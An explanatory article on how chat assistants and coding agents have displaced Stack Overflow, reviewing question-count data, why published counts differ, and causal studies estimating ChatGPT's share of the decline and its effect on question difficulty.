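# Chat assistants in place of Stack Overflow and documentation: effects on developers' productivity and on shared technical knowledge

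## How public answers are made, and what a chat assistant replaces

Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, in September 2008. For most of the next fifteen years, developers whose code didn't work went there or to the official documentation of the language or tool they were using. Many now put the same questions to a chat assistant, a language model that answers in conversation, on a website or inside the code editor. OpenAI released the best known of these, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026).

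Whether switching to chat assistants makes developers more productive is a separate question from what happens to the free public collection of answers, which grew because people who were stuck had to ask publicly.

### A question on Stack Overflow

Vim is a text editor that beginners find hard to close. According to Stack Overflow's *Helping One Million Developers Exit Vim* (2017), developers often end up in it by accident when another tool, such as git (which records successive versions of code), opens it, but not often enough to remember how to exit.

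A developer in this position normally starts with a search engine. If an earlier page has the answer, the developer reads it and goes back to work, leaving only one more page view. If nothing fits, the developer writes a question with a title and up to five tags that name the language or tool. A user called jclancy asked how to exit Vim on 6 August 2012. Quartz's *How to exit the Vim editor?* reported that the question drew seven detailed answers, more than a thousand upvotes and, within five years, over a million visits.

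Users vote questions and answers up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In the data behind *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), questions across the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, received almost three answers on average. Votes help the asker, and later other people with the same problem, choose among them. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, but often doesn't. On a smaller Stack Exchange site for software engineering, the share of questions without an accepted answer rose from 32% to 56% between 2011 and 2020, according to *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange* (2023). Another answer can still outscore the accepted one. Stack Overflow (2026) gives a badge for answers that score more than double the accepted one, and some of these replace an outdated solution.

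People who answer questions are not paid. An upvote earns the author of a post ten reputation points, and points unlock privileges such as voting, commenting and editing other people's posts. Jiang (2025) therefore models contributors as wanting both status and privileges. In *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018), Spolsky describes the points as a way of thanking people, but concedes that a downvote "feels like a slap in the face" and has probably driven some people away.

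Users can also close a question, which stops new answers. The usual grounds are that it duplicates an earlier question or is off-topic, unclear, too broad or a matter of opinion, though the site relaxed its rule on opinion questions for everyone in February 2026. Closing duplicates keeps votes and corrections on one page, which helps readers more than the person who asked. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that nearly half of new users' questions were closed or downvoted.

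Everything users post carries a Creative Commons "share-alike" licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the author and put any adaptation under the same licence. Stack Overflow has also published its whole content as bulk files. For *On the Feasibility of Predicting Questions being Forgotten in Stack Overflow*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) downloaded all 35 files available by September 2019, which gave them 18.1 million questions and 27.6 million answers. Most of what researchers know about the site comes from files like these. Language models also learn from public text of this sort.

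Most views go to a small share of questions. In every three-month or six-month period that Nguyen and colleagues examined, the most viewed 15% of questions drew around 85% of all views, and most of those questions were still in the top group one period later. On the Vim page, an extreme case, seven answers served a million visits, nearly all from people who added nothing and had no need to.

### The same problem in a chat window

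A chat assistant answers a developer's question in seconds. On Stack Overflow, the median wait for an answer was 11 minutes in 2011, when the site was new and answers came quickly. The developer can also paste in the error message and surrounding code, and ask naive follow-up questions without risking a downvote or a closed question. When the assistant's answer is right, few alternatives help a stuck developer more.

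When a chat assistant answers a question, no second expert sees the reply and objects to it, and the next developer with the same problem cannot find the exchange through a search engine. The record of the conversation belongs to the company that runs the model. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) make this point in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, where they warn of an online commons turning into a private database.

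A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and carries out a task over many steps. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again, so the developer may never learn that there was an error. Huxiu's article says that even assistants inside the editor make the act of asking disappear, and Cornelißen writes for teams that now ask only the agent. Researchers can study the questions developers put to a chat assistant through surveys or chat logs, but when an agent handles the problem, there may be no question to post on a forum or to count.

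### Why a public question is a contribution

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing a clear question takes 20 minutes and the answer saves the asker an hour, for a net gain of 40 minutes. Suppose also that the answer saves 500 later readers ten minutes each, or about 83 hours in total. The asker decides based on the 40 minutes, because the 83 hours go to strangers. If an assistant gives the same answer for two minutes' effort, the asker gains 58 minutes and sensibly chooses the assistant, so nobody writes the public page.

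Economists call such an effect on third parties an externality. The shared stock it feeds is a knowledge commons, made up of answers and documentation that many people build and everyone can use. Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom brought the idea to a wide academic audience in their collection *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2006). Older commons, such as pastures and fisheries, suffer when too many people use them. Pollock points out in *The Knowledge Commons is Different* that knowledge does not, since one person's use leaves just as much for the next. In *Digital commons*, Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder (2020) identify the dangers as undersupply and pollution by bad material. A forum faces both when it loses askers and gains machine-written answers.

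Reputation points have always returned only a little of a post's benefit to its writer, who earns them when later readers upvote it. Since a change announced in Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019), an upvote has earned an asker as many points as an answerer. But points give someone who already has an answer little reason to come to the site and post. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that public knowledge is a by-product of private effort, and that agents break the link between the two.

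The 83 hours may not be lost, because those 500 readers can also ask an assistant, which will serve them well for a question as old as the one about Vim. They do lose time when the assistant cannot answer without a public page to learn from, as may happen with a new library or an undocumented fault. Economists have used formal models to study how large that class of problems is and whether the private gains outweigh the loss.

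### Substitutes and complements, asking and reading

One source substitutes for another if people who take up the first use the second less. It complements the second if they use the second more or get more out of it. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) describes how an assistant might either replace a forum's community altogether or help its members answer a wider range of each other's questions. A developer who checks a doubtful ChatGPT reply on Stack Overflow, for example, is using the two as complements.

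The two relations can hold at once for different parts of the same site. Assistants are built partly on the archive of old answers, and Stack Overflow (2025) launched a server through which AI agents can consult it directly. But assistants may also displace the supply of new answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite an earlier instance, the "paradox of re-use", in which Google shows Wikipedia's text in information boxes on its results page, giving people less reason to visit Wikipedia.

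A fall in asking means fewer new pages, while a fall in reading leaves the existing pages as they were but reduces visits, and with them votes and potential contributors. The public files date every surviving question but record reading only as a running total of views, so research focuses heavily on asking. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, state that they use questions as the observable part of consumption and leave out searching and reading. A collapse in questions is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem about how many developers still consult the old answers.

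### The ban on AI-written answers

Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it, as Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* reported. The moderators complained that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*. The answers looked plausible and took no effort to produce, and many were posted by people who lacked the knowledge to check them. The moderators threatened sanctions for posting such answers even if they were otherwise acceptable. The ban turned out not to be temporary, although Stack Exchange has since experimented with its own AI answers, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

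The ban probably did not keep machine-written text out of later posts. Moderators had no certain way of recognising it, and in the summer of 2023 many of them went on strike over a company policy that forbade them to use AI detectors. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model answer 54,575 questions from the site and measured how closely users' answers resembled the model's. Among people who had mainly asked questions before ChatGPT's release, the resemblance rose significantly afterwards. These people may have been getting help from AI, but the resemblance could also have risen because they chose different questions to answer.

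The ban may also have changed the posts people wrote. *Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit and finds that after the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, while the number of posts fell and there seem to have been fewer first-time contributors. But the ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, so the study may attribute some of ChatGPT's effects to the ban, and other studies may do the reverse.

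### Two ways to estimate an effect

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow was falling well before 2022, so simply comparing activity before and after ChatGPT's release would overstate its effect. Researchers mostly use one of two methods to account for the earlier decline.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group that the event did not affect. Suppose two forums each receive 100 questions a week before the event. Afterwards the affected forum receives 70 and the comparison forum 90, so the estimated effect is a loss of 30 − 10 = 20 questions a week. Studies of forums usually work in proportions, and the same figures then give 70/90 ≈ 0.78, a fall of about 22%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, for example, compare Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had trouble reaching ChatGPT, and with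 two mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

The method assumes that, without the event, both groups would have changed in the same way, which is called parallel trends. If the comparison forum also lost some questions to ChatGPT, the estimate comes out too small. If the two groups were already drifting apart, it can be wrong in either direction. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) gives an example of this second problem. After the launch, posts in Reddit communities devoted to idle curiosity fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the same calculation for 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT existed and found that the curiosity communities had already been shrinking by roughly 18% a year against the same comparison group, so the fall after the launch is not clear evidence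 of substitution.

An interrupted time series needs no second group. It extends the earlier trend past the event and measures how far the real figures depart from it. Here a forum has been losing two questions a week when the event arrives after week 4:

| Week | Questions posted | Earlier trend continued | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| 3 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 4 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
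| 5 | 82 | 92 | −10 |
| 6 | 77 | 90 | −13 |
| 7 | 72 | 88 | −16 |

The immediate drop is 10 questions, and the weekly decline grows from two questions to five. Kim and colleagues estimate the immediate change and the change in slope separately for each kind of user. Their estimates also include the effects of anything else that happened in the same week, such as Stack Overflow's ban. Difference-in-differences would not remove the ban's effect either, unless the comparison forums had adopted a ban at the same time.

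### Three things that "productivity" can mean

Claims about assistants and productivity often mix up three outcomes. Time per task is how long a developer needs to finish a defined piece of work, such as fixing one error. It suits laboratory studies, where everyone can get the same assignment. The volume of code is how much a developer or team writes. Researchers commonly measure it by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that colleagues review before accepting. Finished software is the releases, working features and products that reach users.

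Finishing tasks faster does not necessarily lead to more code or earlier releases. If a developer spends one hour of an eight-hour day getting unstuck and an assistant halves that time, the developer gains about 6% of the day. The spare half hour may go into something other than code. If it goes into code, the extra pull requests may wait for the same few reviewers, leaving the release date unchanged. The volume of code can also rise without tasks getting faster, because an assistant tends to write longer code than a person would. Even a sound experiment that times people on small exercises may therefore not show whether they ship more software.

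## How far questions on Stack Overflow fell, and how much ChatGPT caused

Nearly every published figure for Stack Overflow's decline comes from the Data Explorer, a public tool that can query the site's database for monthly question counts. Cornelißen, using data up to 24 October 2026, gives 207,169 questions for March 2014, 109,120 for November 2022, 17,915 for December 2024 and 969 for September 2026. Users had posted 808 in October by the 24th, a pace of roughly 1,040 for the whole month. According to Huxiu, users posted 3,744 in August 2008, when the site was still in a closed test.

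The marketing news site PPC Land reports that Stack Overflow users posted more than two million questions in every year from 2013 to 2017, with a high of 2,183,926 in 2016. The total fell to 1,755,877 in 2019, rose slightly in 2020 and was down to 1,336,266 in 2022. After that the losses grew every year: the total dropped by 41% in 2023 (to 788,512), by 49% in 2024 (to 398,648) and by 73% in 2025 (to 108,981). In spring 2026, the user Steve Bennett compared daily questions with those of a year earlier and found that the year-on-year drop had grown every month since September 2025, from 75.6% to 85.9%.

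### Why published counts disagree

Anyone who looks up a recent month will find several different numbers for it. Here are counts from the same tool at three dates:

| Month | PPC Land, early August 2026 | Huxiu, mid-August 2026 | Cornelißen, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,935 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 3,312 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,072 | 1,705 |
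| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,304 | 1,175 |

The usual explanation is that the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and users and moderators keep deleting posts long after a month has ended, so that month's count shrinks. The count for July 2026, for example, fell by almost a fifth in under three months. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* reports a count of all 216 months made through a separate Stack Exchange interface, and its figure for July, 1,346, falls within the same range.

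Deletion seems to be heaviest while questions are young. A table in TMS Outsource's *Stack Overflow Is Dead* still gives an old count of 25,566 questions for December 2024. About 30% of those questions had been deleted by August 2026, but only 23 more were deleted between August and October. The percentages in news reports therefore depend on when the questions were counted. DevClass' *Coding help on StackOverflow dives as AI assistants rise* quotes a fall of around 76% since ChatGPT's release, which matches the old count. Cornelißen's figures give a fall of 84% from November 2022 to December 2024. PPC Land points out that old months have had more time to lose posts than new ones, so the true decline from the peak is probably steeper than the published one.

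Deletion can't explain all the changes, because it can only lower a count, and the counts for two months in the table rose. The count for December 2025 was 3,862 in January 2026, according to Techzine. It fell to about 3,300 by August, as deletion would predict, but then rose to 4,166 by October. The count for June 2026 rose by 58% between August and October. Stack Overflow may have restored deleted posts or changed which posts its database classes as questions, but both explanations are guesses. In the August data, June looked like the lowest full month on record, and PPC Land noted a 34% rebound in July. That rebound is gone from the October data, where June is well above July.

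This doesn't change the overall fall, which is so large that a few hundred questions either way make no difference, but it does make small movements in recent months unreliable. The series seems to level off near 1,000 questions a month from August to October 2026, but posts from the newest months have had the least time to be removed.

A cruder mistake is to treat the count for part of a month as a monthly total. On 5 January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300. That count covered only the first few days of January, and the full month came to 2,910. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* avoids this by recording only complete months.

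### The decline before ChatGPT

By November 2022, monthly questions were already 47% below their peak. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so it did not cause that decline, and many developers doubt that it caused most of the decline that followed.

People who attribute the decline to something other than ChatGPT mainly blame moderation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* puts the turning point in 2014, when Stack Overflow made its moderation much more efficient. Moderators closed many more questions, closed them faster and removed "low quality" ones. The newsletter's writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, then the company's vice-president of culture and experience, publicly conceded that too many people saw Stack Overflow as "a hostile or elitist place". *I Forgot About the Website I Used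 to Live On* dates the start of the sustained decline to March 2018, when users asked 14.2% fewer questions than in March 2017.

There is some evidence that newcomers fared badly. PPC Land and Huxiu both cite a study of 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, got no reply, or received a negative score without explanation. Huxiu summarizes this as nearly half of new users' questions being closed or marked down, which leaves out the unanswered posts. Getting no answer is discouraging, but it isn't the fault of strict moderators.

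A second explanation is that users had fewer new questions left to ask. According to the blog wiert.me, people had already asked most of the fundamental questions on each topic, few new programming languages had become popular in a decade, and discussion had moved to GitHub, the site where developers share code. One programmer quoted in Futurism's *Stack Underflow* rarely needs to ask anything, because a problem is either easy, already answered, or too obscure for strangers to help with. Figures in simov-labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) seem to support this explanation. In 2012, users posted 87 questions that went on to draw 10,000 views or more for every question that scored below −5, and by 2022 the ratio had nearly reversed. But the ratio would have fallen even if the questions had been equally useful, because a question from 2012 has had ten more years to collect its 10,000 views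 than one from 2022.

Developers also left Stack Overflow for other places to ask questions. Gergely Orosz, in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, recalls that around 2020 developers began joining programming groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking was much more relaxed. One of Orosz's readers blames the site for never offering video answers, which younger programmers prefer.

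All of these causes are plausible for the slow decline, and they probably worked together, but they don't fit its timing well. Moderation tightened in 2014, but the yearly total of questions peaked in 2016, stayed above two million through 2017, and was still above 1.3 million in 2022. An archive also fills up gradually, so saturation would not make the losses jump in a particular winter.

The number of questions posted on Stack Overflow fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. Using this rate favors the explanation that the site was already declining before ChatGPT, because the pandemic had inflated the 2020 total. If the decline had continued at that rate, users would have posted roughly 820,000 questions in 2025, but they posted 108,981.

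Later question counts do not support some sceptics' view that the break came before ChatGPT. *The Mess at Stack Overflow* quotes a blogger, Priyam, who argued in 2023 that the most drastic drop began around April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. But in November 2022, at the end of the pre-ChatGPT period, the site had 109,120 questions, close to that year's monthly average of about 111,000. Any drop that began that April was small compared with the fall over the next two years.

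Moderation may still have contributed to the decline, and the timing does not rule this out. Developers may have put up with closed questions and downvotes while they had no good alternative, then left once they could ask ChatGPT without being treated that way. Huxiu reports one developer's view that AI sped up the decline but that its root cause was a community that had long punished people for trying to take part. If so, ChatGPT would have done less damage to a friendlier site, and the decline cannot be neatly divided between the two causes.

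### Stack Overflow against forums that ChatGPT hardly reached

To measure how much of the fall ChatGPT caused, researchers must estimate how many questions people would have posted without it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues base their estimate on four comparison forums: the Russian-language Stack Overflow, the Chinese site Segmentfault, Mathematics (for university-level questions) and Math Overflow (for research-level ones). ChatGPT was less likely to affect these forums because OpenAI does not offer it in Russia or China, and the free version at the time scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams.

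The outcome is the number of posts a week, counting questions and answers together, from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. That gives 48 weeks before the release and 25 after. The model is

log(posts) = forum effect + week effect + β × treated + error

The forum effect accounts for permanent differences in size between forums, such as Stack Overflow and Segmentfault. The week effect accounts for anything that moved all five forums together, such as Christmas. "Treated" equals 1 for Stack Overflow in the weeks after ChatGPT's release and 0 everywhere else. β therefore measures the extra change on Stack Overflow in those weeks.

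The model works in logarithms, so β is a difference between two logs and has to be converted back into a ratio. The first draft of *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) estimated β at −0.17. This means log(actual posts) − log(expected posts) = −0.17, so actual posts divided by expected posts equals e^(−0.17), or about 0.844. Stack Overflow therefore had about 15.6% fewer posts than it would otherwise have had. The conversion barely changes small coefficients, but a coefficient of −1 would mean a fall of 63%, not 100%.

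The version published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 gives an estimate of −0.163, or a 15.0% decline. The draft used data from 2019 onwards and gave each forum its own straight-line trend, while the published model starts in 2022 and includes those trends only in a robustness check. The two estimates are nearly the same, and they are more independent than they look because the pandemic surge and the earlier decline enter the two calculations in quite different ways.

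The draft's estimate of a 15% fall is imprecise. Its standard error is about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5% to one of 25%. The estimate is also an average over six months in which more and more people were trying ChatGPT. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the effect for each week separately, they found a steady decline that began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

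In raw numbers, weekly posts went from about 60,000 to 40,000 in those six months, a loss of a third. The estimate is smaller because the comparison forums shrank too. Before the release, Stack Overflow had been losing about 7,000 weekly posts each year, so half a year did the work of nearly three. (The published paper says more than five years, which does not fit its own figures.)

The result for questions alone, which corresponds to the monthly series, is weaker. The coefficient is −0.105, a fall of 10%, and is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Answers must therefore have fallen by more than questions. Moderation could explain some of the larger fall in answers, since moderators were deleting AI-written answers under the ban of December 2022 and the public files omit deleted posts.

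In *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (*Information Systems Research*), Xue and colleagues find a larger effect on questions. Using several research designs, they estimate that questions fell by 14.09% on average, with the decline reaching 27.88% by May 2023. The decline deepened in much the same way in the other study.

### What the losses look like across posts and languages

Stack Overflow might have been better off if ChatGPT had taken over only bad questions, but studies disagree on how much the quality of the remaining questions changed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted posts by their vote score five weeks after posting into good (above zero), neutral and bad (below zero). After ChatGPT's release, the share of bad questions stayed flat, while the share of good ones rose slightly for a while and the share of neutral ones fell. The shares for answers did not change.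 Xue and colleagues found instead that the average quality of the remaining questions rose substantially and that simpler questions were more likely to disappear.

Differences between programming languages give more evidence about the cause. Because the other forums use different tags, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used only Stack Overflow for this analysis, running an interrupted time series for each of 69 languages. They measured how much the trend in weekly posts bent after ChatGPT's release, relative to each language's normal variation. Most trends bent downwards, with Python and JavaScript among the hardest hit. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, rose slightly, perhaps because interest in AI was creating questions about it, but the rise was too small to rule out chance.

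Languages with more projects on GitHub tended to lose more questions, with a correlation of −0.45. This is probably because ChatGPT was trained on more code in those languages and answered questions about them better, so more people used it instead of the forum. The correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation between languages, so other factors mattered a good deal too, though salaries made no clear difference.

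Still, the rival explanations don't fit this pattern well. Moderators had no obvious reason to suddenly become harsher towards Python than towards rarer languages in December 2022. Saturation is a better fit, because the popular languages also have the fullest archives. But the method measures a change in each language's own trend, and the earlier trend should already include the effect of a slowly filling archive.

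In Stack Overflow's survey of May 2023, developers who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points (2.7% in relative terms) less likely to contribute weekly than similar developers who did not, a small difference compared with a 25% fall in posts. However, the survey recruited mostly through Stack Overflow, so people who had already left the site were unlikely to see it. A single survey also cannot establish whether developers started using ChatGPT before or after they lost interest in the forum.

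### Whether the comparison forums hold up

Some developers in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, so the estimate is probably too small. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cannot tell how many people bypassed the block, but they report that the results hold when they exclude both forums. Russia's invasion of Ukraine early in the study period also visibly affected the data from the Russian forum. If the war was still reducing activity there in 2023, the comparison again understates the effect on Stack Overflow.

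Without those two forums, the comparison depends entirely on mathematics. University terms drive much of the demand on such sites, and the week effect removes only the seasonal patterns that all the forums share. If mathematics students ask a lot in spring and programmers do not, an estimate based on only one spring after the release could include that seasonal difference in ChatGPT's effect. The best reassurance is the draft's longer run of data, which covers several earlier springs.

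The mathematics sites also provide evidence against moderation as the cause of the decline, because they run on the same Stack Exchange software, with the same points and voting. In the first half of 2023, questions still fell much further on Stack Overflow than on the mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was a poor substitute. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a blog written by an AI system, repeats an argument from an online discussion that all Stack Exchange sites show the same decline, however each community moderates. If so, moderation on Stack Overflow alone cannot explain it.

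Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, since ChatGPT must also have drawn a few questions away from the comparison forums. They are right about that contamination, but the lower bound would not hold if something else had reduced questions on Stack Overflow alone that winter, as the ban on AI answers may have done. The moderators' strike does not affect this estimate because it began in June 2023, just after the data end.

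Deleted posts probably also make the measured fall smaller than the real one. The researchers downloaded their data in early June 2023, when posts from early 2022 had been subject to deletion for more than a year and the newest posts for almost no time. The data therefore show less activity before ChatGPT than there was.

### The previous winter, and Reddit

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, by Burtch, Lee and Chen, compares Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier instead of with other forums. The study counts daily questions under each of the 50 most popular tags from October 2022 to mid-March 2023, and uses the same tags from October 2021 to mid-March 2022 as the control. Subtracting the earlier winter's change removes any seasonal pattern common to both years, such as a dip at Christmas and a recovery in January. Questions per topic dropped markedly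 after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this result as a drop of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

This design controls for the seasons better than a comparison with the mathematics forums does. It also cancels out a steady decline, which would affect both winters equally. But it cannot remove effects specific to the winter of 2022–23. For instance, many technology companies laid off staff in those months, and people who have lost their jobs may ask fewer questions about work. Comparisons with the Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums would not reveal such an effect either, since few of their users worked for those companies.

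Burtch, Lee and Chen repeated the calculation for Reddit communities on the same programming topics, where many users are similar to Stack Overflow's, and found no sign of a decline. If developers had just had less work or fewer problems, those communities should have shrunk too. The result makes it much more likely that something particular to Stack Overflow made it replaceable.

The researchers attribute the lack of a measured decline on Reddit to "social fabric". Stack Overflow is for exchanging information and discourages chat, while people go to Reddit's developer communities partly for company, which ChatGPT did not replace. This fits the evidence, but so do other explanations. The Reddit figures count all posts, including news, jokes and finished projects, so more posts about AI could have offset a fall in requests for help. People who gave up on Stack Overflow may also have taken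 their questions to Reddit and made up for others who left. The data did not include the JavaScript, jQuery and Django communities. JavaScript was one of the languages that lost most on Stack Overflow, so its Reddit community was one of the places where a decline would have been easiest to find.

Burtch, Lee and Chen find that the fall on Stack Overflow itself varied by topic, as in the study of 69 languages. Questions about Python, the styling language CSS and the data library pandas fell a lot, while those about Amazon's cloud services, Docker (a tool for packaging software) and the business framework Spring fell much less. A question about pandas usually fits in a few lines of code that anyone can run, but one about a company's cloud set-up depends on private details that were never in ChatGPT's training data.

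They also estimated the fall in reading, which most studies don't. Using daily visits to the 1,000 most popular websites, they found a weighted mix of other sites that closely tracked Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT, and used it to predict the traffic afterwards. About a million fewer people a day visited than predicted, a shortfall of 12%. The data begin only in September 2022, so the mix was matched to Stack Overflow's traffic over about three months, and a good match over so short a period can be partly luck. If the estimate is right, reading fell less than asking in the first months. The company also relies on this distinction. Slashdot reported that in October 2026 its head of community said predictions of Stack Overflow's death confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge.

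Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted 674,425 questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after. That 14.3% drop is almost exactly Xue and colleagues' average, but the match is a coincidence. A simple before-and-after count mixes ChatGPT's effect with those of Christmas and the older decline, although the total here happens to be reasonable.

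### From a quarter to 99%

The causal studies give fairly similar estimates, but only for a short period. By spring 2023, ChatGPT had probably cut activity on Stack Overflow by between 20% and 30%. These estimates are too small to attribute the whole 99.1% fall from November 2022 to September 2026 to ChatGPT. Applying the largest, 27.88%, to the 109,120 questions asked in November 2022 leaves about 78,700 a month. By September 2026 the monthly count was 969, a further 81-fold drop that none of these studies covers.

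Researchers also can't simply run the same statistical models on newer data. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues extended their chart to spring 2024, when weekly posts had fallen to about 30,000, but chose not to extend their estimate. By then people in Russia and China had models as good as the original ChatGPT, some of them free to download, and newer models had become far better at mathematics. As a result, none of the four comparison forums could still serve as a baseline. Comparisons with the previous winter have the same problem from late 2023 on, because ChatGPT was already available in the earlier winter.

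AI tools also improved and spread. In the surveys that Stack Overflow reviews in *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. An estimate from early 2023 therefore reflects a weak chatbot that a minority of developers used. By 2026, most developers had agents that fix an error before anyone thinks of asking about it. The steepest proportional falls in questions came in 2025 and 2026, long after the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off, which suggests that these changes mattered. This evidence rests only on timing, however, and other things were happening in the same years.

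Most visitors used to reach Stack Overflow from a search engine, and Google now often shows an AI-written summary above its results. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, reported by PPC Land, these summaries cut clicks to outside websites by 39.8% when they appeared. The experiment covered searches in general, so the figure for programming questions may differ. But people who don't visit Stack Overflow are unlikely to post there, and the site would have lost these visits even if its visitors had never used a chat assistant.

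As a forum shrinks, it also becomes a worse place to ask questions. The Diff's *Inside the Decline of Stack Exchange* explains that Stack Overflow needs a critical mass of both askers and answerers, and that these are often the same people, expert in one technology and stuck in another. When askers leave, the site may therefore lose the answers they would have written. Counts by Da Silva and colleagues show an early sign of this. In the five months before ChatGPT, 37% of questions had no answer by the end of the period, compared with 43% in the five months after, even though there were fewer questions.

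The supply of future answerers also shrank. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports on a study of seven Stack Exchange sites by Junlei Du and colleagues. On the sites that AI could serve best, newcomers after ChatGPT's release were about half as likely as earlier newcomers to be taking part twelve months later. Orosz adds that the decline also feeds itself more slowly through search. With fewer new questions, pages go out of date and attract fewer visitors, which reduces the number of questions further.

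The site's own conduct may also have contributed to the decline. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* cites a study of the 2023 moderators' strike, based on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, which concluded that years of worsening relations between the company and its volunteers led to the strike and that AI policy only triggered it. Poleg treats both the strike and the policy changes that followed as further breaks in the data series, and warns against attributing everything after 2022 to AI. PPC Land, by contrast, calls the question count an unusually clean measure of one decision, whether a programmer types a question into a public form or a chat window. That was close to true in early 2023, but by 2026 the same programmer might have let an agent handle the error, read a summary on Google, or decided not to post because their last question got no reply.

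How much of the later collapse ChatGPT caused depends partly on whether one counts the developers who left because others had already gone. Suppose an assistant draws away a quarter of the askers, and half of the rest then leave because nobody is around to answer. The second loss would not have happened without the first, but a developer in the second group might never have used an assistant. That developer would return to a busy forum, unlike someone who left because an agent does the job better.

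## Which questions and which contributors left

The fall in questions would matter less if chat assistants had replaced only the easy ones, because the archive already answers most of those and volunteers would have more time for problems that need an expert. Several studies point this way. Xue and colleagues found that simpler questions were more likely to disappear. Helic and Santos's *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* found in two years of data that the remaining questions had become longer and harder. Kaye's *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find* describes a study of Stack Exchange in which casual users took their simple questions to ChatGPT but still relied on people for complex ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues saw little change in votes, but votes reflect how useful readers find a question, and an easy question, like the one about Vim, can be very useful.

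In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea over a longer period, using more than two million questions on 30 programming languages, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They assessed how hard each question was and how much people had already written about its subject.

### Sorting questions by difficulty

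Four trained people sorted 324 random questions as basic, intermediate or advanced, following published criteria. All four agreed on only 124. Han and colleagues used those 124 to check a language model, which then sorted 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the five years.

Before ChatGPT's release, an average of 33.5% of questions were basic and 53.3% were intermediate. Three years later, about 6.7% were basic and 35.1% were intermediate, while the share of advanced questions had risen from 15% to 53.8%. The final shares add up to only 95.6%, so at least one is slightly off or the model left some questions unsorted.

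The 124 questions people agreed on were the clear cases, so they don't show how well the model handles the majority, on which people disagreed. Random mistakes would blur the three levels without creating a trend. A bigger worry is that people may now write questions differently. A developer who has already tried an assistant may post a longer, more technical description, and a model might then rate the same problem as harder. A second language model gave similar results, but it could share that bias.

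The sample also looks odd towards the end. In December 2025 the whole site received about 125 questions a day, so 30 Python questions a day would have been almost a quarter of the total, although Python's share over the five years was only about 15%. In the last weeks the researchers may therefore have used nearly every Python question available, and perhaps some twice.

Han and colleagues' other measure of difficulty, cyclomatic complexity, requires no judgement. It counts the decision points in code. A program that runs straight through scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. The researchers calculated it for the code in people's questions. For Python, it was stable in the year before ChatGPT and then rose. Across the 13 languages with enough code to measure, it was 4.9% above the earlier trend after three years.

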